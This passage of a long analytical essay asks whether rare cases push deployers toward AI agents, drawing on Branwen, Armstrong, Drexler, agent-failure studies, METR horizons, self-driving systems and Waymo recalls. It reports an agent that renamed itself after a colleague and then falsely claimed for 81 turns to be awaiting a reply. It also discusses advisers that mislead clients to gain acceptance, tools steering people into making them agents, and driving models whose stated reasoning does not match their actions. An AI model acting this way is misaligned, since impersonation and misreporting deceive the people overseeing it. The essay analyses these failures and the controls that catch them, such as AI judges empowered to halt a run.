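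2. A person in the process limits its speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even infinitely fast software could only double its speed.
3. As the AI improves, the person contributes less and may start to do harm. In chess between teams of people and computers, from about 2007 games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including misclicks.
4. Some users will choose agents, and in markets or war they will have an advantage over those who don't.

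Branwen concludes that people will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The speed limit in the second premise is Amdahl's law. If a person takes up a share *h* of the total time, faster software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. This limit matters most when every decision has to pass through a person, as it would at a trading firm that required approval for every trade. Under human fallback, only the rare cases go to a person. Suppose a system answers 98% of requests in one second and staff take ten minutes over each of the others. Staff then account for 92% of the average wait, but 98% of customers never wait for them.

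The chess example is also a poor guide to rare cases. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a person can't help by knowing something the rules leave out. But someone who handles an estate return may know what the shop's policy was meant to achieve.

Branwen concedes that unusual situations, regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will remain. So in this part of the essay, rare cases are mostly a reason to delay or avoid adopting agents, while the pressure to adopt them comes from speed and labour costs across all cases.

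AI developers also push deployers toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. The best products on sale may therefore be agents, whether or not a deployer's rare cases require one.

### Branwen's claim about learning

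The second claim is more relevant to rare cases. It assumes that a system learns much more from some examples than from others. After 10,000 ordinary tax returns, another one adds almost nothing, but the first estate return may add a lot. A system that chooses its own examples should therefore learn faster than one that takes whatever comes.

A system that chooses what to test can need far fewer tests. Suppose it has to find the weight at which parcels start to jam a machine, to within 0.1% of the possible range. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if the parcels are chosen at random, but only about ten if it always tests the middle of the range that remains. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range.

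Branwen's next premise is that records of expert behaviour leave out the situations that experts avoid. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because good players never use them. A program that plays against itself will run into these strategies and learn the right response. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by predicting human moves, and became superhuman through self-play.

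An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. Branwen infers that a tool may be safe in that it takes no actions, but still be unsafe because it fails outside routine use.

Recent progress supports part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, has driven gains in coding and maths. But this evidence is about training, and a developer can let a model explore in a simulator and then deploy it as an adviser with no tools. Branwen also counts as agency some choices that give a system no power over anything outside itself, such as which part of an image to process or how long to keep computing.

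The learning claim is a good reason to let AI systems act during training, but a much weaker reason to let them act on customers' accounts. A shop would not want its agent to issue wrong refunds to learn which refunds are wrong.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, and for almost any goal, he argues, the most effective way to use it is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so readily, that it is effectively in charge.

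One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop has no reason to create an agent that keeps going. Someone replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the tool does, and the plan it suggests could still be to build an agent. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps gives bounded answers every day. Someone answered that Google had narrowed the search to sensible driving routes in advance, and that doing this safely is the hard part. In reply, a commenter said they thought an AI with a human-level grasp of language could narrow the search itself, by using context or asking for clarification.

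A third objection was that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. The reply was that the system might only be ranking plans, with the plan to turn it into an agent ranked first.

In the discussion, one participant concedes that the argument holds in a toy example and says the real question is how far it generalises. At an ordinary deployer, a manager can still reject a plan to give the model refund powers. Gradual change is a more likely route to an agent. Another commenter asks how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A shop might let its adviser look up orders, then book collections, then pay small refunds. Each change would save a few minutes on unusual requests, and the shop would end up with an agent without anyone having decided to deploy one.

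### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI can cover a very broad range of needs without one general agent. People value AI for the services it provides, such as translation or engineering design, and no single service needs every ability. Broad coverage therefore takes many services and a way to create new ones, and AI can increasingly do the work of creating them. Drexler calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services.

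A system can have broad knowledge without being an agent. A translation service might translate better with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. A design service could use separate components to discuss the client's wishes, turn them into specifications, and generate and test designs. None of these components would need a goal beyond its own task.

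Drexler also separates development from use, which answers much of Branwen's claim about learning. Developers can devote extensive resources to exploration and then release a stable product. They can also pool experience from many machines. If each robot encounters a certain problem once in ten years, a fleet of 3,650 will encounter it about once a day.

Drexler agrees that competition favours AI control of fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. For slower, high-level decisions, he argues that a system able to make an excellent choice could instead offer people excellent options, so that they keep their authority and lose little by doing so.

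Drexler's treatment of advice also bears on Armstrong's worry about plans that hide their purpose. If developers optimise an adviser for results, it will in effect maximise

Pr(the client accepts) × (expected value if the client accepts),

and it can raise the first factor by misleading the client. If developers optimise only for the second factor, the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advice that is appealing over advice that is good.

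Drexler argues against the need for a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. The services he describes include agents with stable, bounded tasks, so his argument leaves room for agency. Rare cases are also a problem for his argument because, by definition, nobody has built a service for them. A deployer could build a new service, but that brings back the fixed cost of a patch unless AI makes development very cheap. Alternatively, the deployer could combine existing services in an order nobody specified. In the sofa case, a coordinating component might search the orders, have another service check the documents, and then choose between a refund and a cheque. That component is an agent in the sense used here, even if every service it calls is narrow. Drexler gives good reasons to doubt that rare cases require one general agent with broad powers, but handling them may still require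 some agency.

### Stopping or asking for help

The best counterexample to the premise is a system that is general enough to recognise when it can't handle a case, and then stops or asks. It needs broad knowledge but only one simple action. Drexler suggests that the system ask only when it predicts that people will care about the outcome but is unsure whether they will approve. The estate return meets both conditions, but the choice between two equally good collection times does not.

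A system that can pause and pass rare cases to a person, as a truck can pull over, doesn't need to solve each one itself. The deployer needs a safe way to pause and has to pay for the person's time. When pausing safely is easy and the person's time costs little, as with most unusual refunds, rare cases create little pressure to use an agent.

The weak point of agents is noticing that something has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

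In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An early message saying it couldn't reach Turner would have been far more useful.

Sometimes the software around the model causes the failure. In 26 of the 58 failed runs of one hand-built system, a content filter cut off the coordinating model, and the software then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. A fixed rule to report the failure would have handled these cases.

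The researchers studied only failures, so the percentages don't show how often agents notice their mistakes in general. An AI model also did the annotation, and the logs come from older agents. Still, Wang and colleagues found that a few kinds of control could have caught most of the failures, including independent AI judges that read the evidence the agents ignored. Such a judge only needs the power to halt a run, so a deployer can make its system better at stopping without giving it more freedom to act.

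### How errors add up, and how recovery helps

When an agent resolves a case by itself, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is 60.5% for 50 steps and falls below half at 69.

Agents can do better than this because they can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its failed steps, the chance of success becomes

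[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^*n*.

The table shows the result when each step has a 99% chance of success at the first attempt.

| Steps | No recovery | Agent repairs half its failures | Agent repairs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 81.9% |

For long jobs, the ability to recover from failures can matter as much as accuracy at each step. In a 50-step job, repairing 90% of failures has the same effect as raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9%.

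Recovery gets harder as jobs get longer, though. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on workloads of different sizes and measured how often they fixed a failed goal within seven further checks. The average recovery rate fell from 87.9% to 73.0% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. In the formula, for a job of 50 steps that each have a 99% chance of success, that drop would lower the chance of completing the job from 94% to 87%.

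A check had revealed these failures. *ASIWorld* (2026) put agents in a simulated survival world, where most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often only after much trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them. Some left out small final steps after a long main task, even though they had read the instructions early on. A shop's agent might likewise recover from a rejected payment but never notice that it had refunded the wrong person.

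A retry can also do harm. Wang and colleagues point out that when software returns an agent to an earlier state, the agent may repeat actions it has completed, including payments. Ordinary software can attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system ignores duplicates. But an agent writes its request anew each time, so the repeated request may not match the first one's key. The formula would count such a step as repaired even if the customer had received two refunds.

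### What success on long tasks shows

The nonprofit METR measures how well agents complete longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check the results.

These horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Long tasks are therefore no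 longer out of reach, even though the formula for 50 steps might suggest otherwise.

But a deployer usually needs much better than even odds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Any estimate of it depends on how the risk of failure changes over the course of a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes.

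Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts. The change followed an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the curve

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *s* sets the time scale and κ is below 1 if the risk falls. Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With κ at 0.7, the same 40-hour horizon would give 99% success only on tasks of about six minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but they show how little a 50% horizon tells a deployer that needs 99% reliability on short jobs.

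Zhao shows that we can't tell from such curves whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. Average success is 41% at four hours and 29% at eight. The risk seems to fall after the first four hours only because almost all the longer successes come from the easier tasks.

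Repeated runs help to tell the two explanations apart. Zhao cites research in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than for a single run. It would have been four times shorter if every task of a given length were equally hard and the risk were constant. METR's data also suggest that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

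Repeated runs can also show whether an AI fails on particular kinds of task or unpredictably on all of them, which is the question Thompson raised. Since a company can't wait for four estate returns, it can instead run one recorded request many times in a test copy of its systems.

Someone still has to know what the correct result is. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a refund policy doesn't say who may claim the refund on an estate return, no automatic check can confirm that the agent decided correctly, even though the return might take a member of staff only 20 minutes, far less than the longest tasks agents can now finish.

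## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to respond to an unusual scene within a second or so, while a customer service agent can spend several minutes on an unusual refund. The car's computer has to fit inside the car, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo and the chip company NVIDIA have both built general models into driving systems under these constraints and described how the systems work. Waymo has also had to tell regulators when its cars mishandled rare cases on public roads.

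### From many modules to a few large models

Early self-driving software consisted of many specialised modules. One might detect pedestrians, another track cars, and another notice when a traffic light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai calls this design "modular spaghetti" and writes that it becomes unmaintainable at scale. A rare scene, such as a police officer waving cars past a crash, could require changes to several modules at once. Waymo moved to fewer, larger models that learn from data which features of a scene matter.

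Some companies go further and train a single "end-to-end" network to turn camera images directly into driving decisions. The Japanese company Turing tests one on city streets. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026) reports that Turing has shown it driving on snowy roads and in places for which it had no extra training. Thirumalai objects that engineers can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision. In Motional's article *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026) adds that many end-to-end designs struggle with complex edge cases. Both companies have their own designs to defend, but much of the industry seems to agree with them. A PwC consultant at the same event as Turing said that most developers now combine an end-to-end network with rules that enforce safety limits.

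Waymo also combines large models with a separate check. In outline, its software goes through four steps:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It works quickly and identifies the objects around the car.
2. A slower vision-language model, which relates images to text, interprets the scene from the camera data. This is the component that Waymo trained using Gemini.
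3. A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.
4. A validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

For the burning vehicle, the vision-language model adds a signal that the scene is dangerous, and the decoder can then plan a different route. This general model supplies one of the inputs to the plan but doesn't steer the car, which can still brake for a pedestrian without waiting for it.

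The validation layer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a bad path in one rare scene in 100, and the validator misses one bad path in 100. If their mistakes are independent, a bad path gets through in one rare scene in 10,000. If both always miss the same traffic cones, the rate is one in 100. Waymo calls the layer independent but also says the decoder produces signals for validation, so the decoder and the layer probably share some information about the scene. A closed lane is hard for the layer to catch because it is often physically clear, so driving into it breaks no physical limit. The layer can apply the traffic law only if the software has recognised the closure.

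The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with a similar structure. If none of the training scenes contains a fire, the small model may not keep what the large one learned about fires. Waymo therefore needs rare scenes for training as well as testing.

### Making rare scenes to order

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the simulated scenes match what a real car's sensors would record. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

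Engineers can create a scene by typing a description, rearrange the other road users, or send the simulated car along a different route from the recorded one. They can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, including videos from Norway and American national parks. A simulator trained only on Waymo's own recordings would have little basis for simulating something as rare as an elephant.

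The simulation is closed-loop, so other traffic reacts to what the car does. In an open-loop replay, a lorry that braked in the recording brakes at the same moment whatever the car does, so engineers can't tell whether a swerve would have caused a second problem. Waymo also has an AI "critic" that searches driving logs for poor behaviour. The company generates better responses to the events the critic finds, trains the driving model on those responses, and tests the retrained model in simulation before releasing it.

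All this makes patching easier. With a simulator like Waymo's, the engineers whose delivery robot stopped for garden hoses could simulate 100 hoses instead of waiting for the fleet to encounter them. Drexler proposed this separation, with broad capabilities in development and a stable, bounded product on the road. A general model can thus help a narrow system stay competitive.

The simulator's scenes still have to come from a person or a log. Thirumalai writes that it's impossible to find every edge case on the road, and a list of prompts probably can't cover them all either. Engineers also need to know the right response to each scene. They won't learn how deep the water must be before a car should turn back just by generating a thousand floods.

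### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA supplies carmakers with computers and driving models. Its Alpamayo models use camera images to produce a planned path and a written explanation of it. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told the Japanese summit that older models imitate common driving patterns well but have trouble with rare cases they haven't learned, while Alpamayo reasons through a situation step by step. The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026 and has 34 billion parameters.

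To run the model in cars, NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion parameters through distillation and quantization, which stores each number less precisely. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes one such model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which saves computing power on routine roads by writing out its reasoning only in scenes that need it. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path, during which a car at 65 mph travels about five metres.

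NVIDIA also trained the model in a closed-loop simulator, which improved its driving there by 48.9% over the best version without such training. This supports Branwen's claim that systems learn better by acting, but all of this training took place in simulation.

In NVIDIA's safety design, a conventional planner and the reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and picks one. This can be better than using either alone. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes, 100 of them rare, and the conventional planner is better in ordinary scenes while the reasoning model is better in rare ones.

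| Who plans the path | Mistakes in 9,900 ordinary scenes | Mistakes in 100 rare scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Reasoning model only | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Layer uses the reasoning model in every rare scene | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Layer uses the reasoning model in half the rare scenes | 10 | 35 | 45 |

On its own, the reasoning model would drive worse than the conventional planner, but adding it cuts mistakes by a quarter, to 45, even if the layer switches to it in only half the rare scenes. False alarms add few mistakes. If the layer also switched to the reasoning model in a tenth of the ordinary scenes, the total would rise to about 49.

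A deployer can therefore add a general model for rare cases without relying on it for all the driving. The layer can compare two finished plans, whereas a router has to choose a model before any answer is available. The layer needs a way to tell which plan is better, and if it checks only for collisions, it may choose a smooth path into a closed lane.

### Tests on rare scenes

Most driving data contains few rare scenes, so researchers have begun to collect them separately. Motional's nuReasoning dataset has 20,000 clips selected from 10,000 hours of human driving, or one for every half hour. That rate depends on a broad definition of "rare", because the clips include hard braking and aggressive cut-ins, which many drivers meet fairly often. Kannan argues that there are far too many edge cases for anyone to devise a protocol for each one.

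Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested models on part of KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 scenarios that they had recorded over two years. The dataset, which first appeared in March 2026, concentrates on road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and high-speed overtaking. Each model received camera images and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and had to plan a path.

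The researchers scored each path by comparing it with several reference paths. A path like the human expert's earned 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earned 7, and a reasonable path that ignored the instruction earned 4. Leaving the road without a crash earned 1, and a crash earned 0. Paths in the top three categories lost up to two points if they were jerky or winding.

The last column of the table shows how often models that wrote out their reasoning carried out every action they had stated.

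| Model | Type | Average score | Scenarios in which it did everything it stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving model without written reasoning | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | Driving model without written reasoning | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Driving model with reasoning | 3.91 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving model with reasoning | 4.69 | 16% |
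| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 3.57 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General model | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General model | 4.18 | 33% |

The three general models had no driving-specific training, yet all scored higher than the driving models that don't reason in writing. This is some of the best evidence that broad training helps with rare road scenes. It isn't conclusive, because none of the models had trained on this dataset, and the older driving models may have struggled with unfamiliar camera positions as well as unfamiliar situations. Written reasoning is also not enough by itself, since AutoVLA uses it and still scored lower than two of the models that don't.

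Even Alpamayo 2 did poorly in absolute terms. Wagner and colleagues write that most reasoning models typically produced a path that was safe but contrary to the instruction. That might be acceptable if a taxi misses a turn, but less so if the instruction is to leave a lane that is about to end.

The mismatch between stated actions and planned paths was widespread. A model might write that the lane ahead was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. When the researchers used a simple model of a car's motion to convert the stated actions into paths, eight of the ten models they tested this way scored higher, so those eight had described a better response than the one they planned.

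The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, as their planned paths were better than their stated actions. Alpamayo 2 scored slightly higher, at 5.10, when the researchers hid its reasoning from the part that plans the path, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. Its advantage in rare scenes therefore probably doesn't come from the text it writes while driving, though training on written reasoning may have helped. NVIDIA presents the explanations as a major feature, but an engineer who reads one after an incident can't assume that it explains what the car did.

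The test was open-loop, so the other road users never reacted to the model's plan. The researchers found a correlation of 0.59 between the open-loop scores and closed-loop scores from a simulator, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

### A small model that beat Alpamayo

In November 2026, a driving model with 68 million parameters did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. The model, described in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), is 500 times smaller than Alpamayo 2 Super. Its inputs are a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the planned route. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on one machine with eight graphics chips, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with the 80,000 hours NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo 1.

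KE:SAI got these results partly by preventing two shortcuts. Most driving data shows ordinary driving, in which a car's current speed predicts its speed a moment later well. A model can therefore do well in training by keeping its speed, but then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also learn to steer toward each route point, even one that lies off the road.

The developers added these inputs in stages. The model first learned to interpret images, then to drive with its speed as an input, and then to follow as many as three route points. In the last stage, the developers removed each point with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples had no route points (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), and in those the model had to rely on the camera.

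Both shortcuts fail when a scene departs from the usual pattern, so preventing them may help a narrow model with rare cases for very little extra effort. But the AlpaSim result is direct evidence about rare cases only if most of the test scenes were rare or KE:SAI scored the rare ones separately. An overall average can hide a large difference on rare scenes. For example, if 5% of test scenes are rare, a large model could score 20 points higher than a small one on those and 2 points lower on the rest. The large model would then score 0.9 points lower overall, despite being much better at the rare cases its buyer is paying for it to handle.

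The small model also trained on about seven hours of scenes from AlpaSim's training set, which may have made the simulator's images familiar. The result is good evidence that a small, well-trained model can handle much of ordinary driving, and that developers should try better training before using a bigger model. It doesn't show that small models match large ones in the long tail. Running KE:SAI's model on the scenarios that Wagner and colleagues collected would test this better, and would also allow a comparison with Alpamayo 2, which did better than Alpamayo 1.5.

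### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have dealt with rare cases on public roads at a scale that no test can match. The company has to report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Because Waymo owns the cars, it carries out recalls itself by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles | Waymo's first response |
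|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Updated the software |
| Entering flooded fast roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Excluded risky times and places |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped freeway driving |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Updated the software |

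The first three totals come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The November figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the recall documents. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) mentions another report that put the November total at 3,871, but that is the number in the July filing. The totals rose mostly because Waymo's fleet grew, as each recall covered all or nearly all of its driverless cars at the time.

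#### School buses

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus problem began in August 2025, when Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With both in place, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

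This is the kind of failure Wentworth had in mind when he argued that the hard problems come from interactions between parts. Keeping out of the way of buses and predicting what they will do are both sensible, and an engineer who tested the old feature in July would have found nothing wrong. The fault appeared only when Waymo combined it with the new method.

Waymo traced at least 12 traffic citations to the fault. By November 17, 2025, it had updated every affected car to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. But a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after that date (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle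 enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was adequate. The update may have failed, or it may have fixed one cause and left others. In the Austin incident of January 2026, for instance, the car stopped and then drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, which no change to the car's priorities would have prevented.

Waymo could have narrowed the domain instead. The Austin school district asked it to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off children, and NHTSA asked whether it would. Waymo evidently kept at least some cars on the road at those times, since the January incident happened while children were boarding. A restriction of three hours per school day would cover 15 hours a week, or 9% of the time. Those hours would include part of the rush hour, so Waymo would probably lose more than 9% of its revenue.

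#### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars off fast roads when the risk of flooding was high. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

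Waymo had published its simulated flood two months earlier. That scene showed a quiet cul-de-sac, and the company hasn't said whether it used simulated floods to train its cars. Still, being able to simulate a flood hadn't ensured that its cars would respond correctly to one. The software had already recognised the water, so recognition wasn't the main problem either.

#### Freeways

Waymo restricted freeway driving after six events in Phoenix in April 2026, when its cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. It did so again after seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

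Waymo combined several remedies. It improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also collected better information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25, more than five weeks after restricting it.

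The problem came back, and Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 10, another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a Bay Area freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways starting November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all five operating areas where it had offered such trips (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California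 DMV Restriction*).

The filings don't show whether the June update made the cars safer in construction zones. The July filing lists 13 cars that entered such zones over 38 days in spring, and the November recall lists 11 incidents over 40 days in autumn. These counts aren't directly comparable, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, the fleet had grown by autumn, and neither count comes with the number of freeway miles driven. The update may have cut the rate a great deal, but the DMV still considered it too high.

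The term "closed lane" covers many arrangements of cones, signs, barriers and police cars. A patch that works for one layout may not work for the next, so closed-lane failures may be harder to patch than their repetition in a failure log suggests. Engineers may have to handle hundreds of kinds of case that a recall notice describes as one.

Several cars also made the same mistake on the same day. Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a row of cones that misleads one may well mislead the next. The first car's mistake can trigger a warning that keeps the others away, which requires no general model.

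Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. The DMV still closed the freeways to Waymo because its cars kept driving into places where people were working. This supports the premise that rare cases can decide much of a system's value, since a handful of incidents stopped all of Waymo's paid freeway trips despite its good average record.

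#### Police hand signals

Waymo's hand-signal recall is the most direct evidence about general models in the car. In August 2026, Waymo used a police officer directing traffic at a crash as its example of a scene that calls for a vision-language model. In November, it recalled its whole fleet because the cars might not stay stopped for such hand signals. It had already updated the software when it filed the recall.

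Outsiders can't tell from this what went wrong. The small onboard model may have misread the officer's gesture, or it may have read it correctly but had too little influence on the car's path. Either way, the system still needed a patch despite including a model with broad knowledge.

The school-bus and flood filings describe cars that responded to the right thing but chose the wrong action. Wagner and colleagues similarly found that most of the models they tested described a sensible response and then planned a worse one. Better recognition alone won't fix these failures. The software also has to rank its aims correctly, for example by putting a child's safety above the risk of holding up a bus, and engineers can sometimes set that ranking with a rule.

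### More general, but little more agentic

Waymo now uses general models to help its cars interpret scenes and to supply rare scenes for training and testing. This has made the software more general, but the cars still only drive, within areas and conditions that Waymo has approved. The one new ability a passenger might notice is a better response to a strange scene.

The evidence for greater agency is much weaker. Waymo's cars already chose their own manoeuvres before the company added a model trained with Gemini, and that model contributes a signal without gaining goals or tools of its own. NVIDIA's reasoning model has more influence because it proposes a complete path, but the arbitration layer can select the conventional path instead. The clearest increase in the cars' freedom came from Waymo's update after the San Francisco power cut, and that update didn't depend on a general model.

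Self-driving cars have both gained and lost authority to operate. Waymo has expanded into new cities and, for a time, onto freeways. When its cars mishandled floods and construction zones, it first narrowed their operating domain, within a day in the flood case. Regulators can also withdraw authority, as the DMV did, even if a company believes its cars are capable.

Driving therefore supports the claim that rare cases push developers toward general models, at least as components and as tools for building narrow systems. It is a poor test of whether rare cases push deployers toward agents, because a driverless car has to act on its own from the start. A more agentic car might phone the highway department about a closed ramp, or agree with other cars on which should reverse out of a blocked street. Waymo's remote staff already deal with the police after a crash, and leaving such tasks to them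 may cost less than building a car that can do them.

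## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Unlike a taxi company, which can't rearrange the streets, a factory can rearrange almost everything around a robot. A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed in advance. A clamp called a fixture holds every part in the same position, and the parts are nearly identical because the factory rejects any that aren't, so the robot can weld a door panel without software that recognises one. A fence keeps people out, and opening its gate stops the robot.

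When a factory changes its product, engineers have to build new fixtures and write a new program, even if the new part is only slightly different. Toropov (2026) says in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that the usual ways to control a robot are to write specialised code for each task or to collect data to train a model. So product changes may lead a factory to want a more general robot even if rare cases never occur.

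### Variety returns in the warehouse

Amazon's warehouse workers put items onto storage shelves more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow: Robotic Packing of Items into Fabric Pods* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had done this job over 500,000 times in a working warehouse. One building can hold more than a million different items, and new ones keep arriving, so the robot often has only approximate data on an item's size and weight. The shelves are crowded fabric bins with elastic bands across the front.

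Earlier robots dealt with much less variety. Amazon's contests from 2015 to 2017 used only tens of different items. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that its robot picked about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person.

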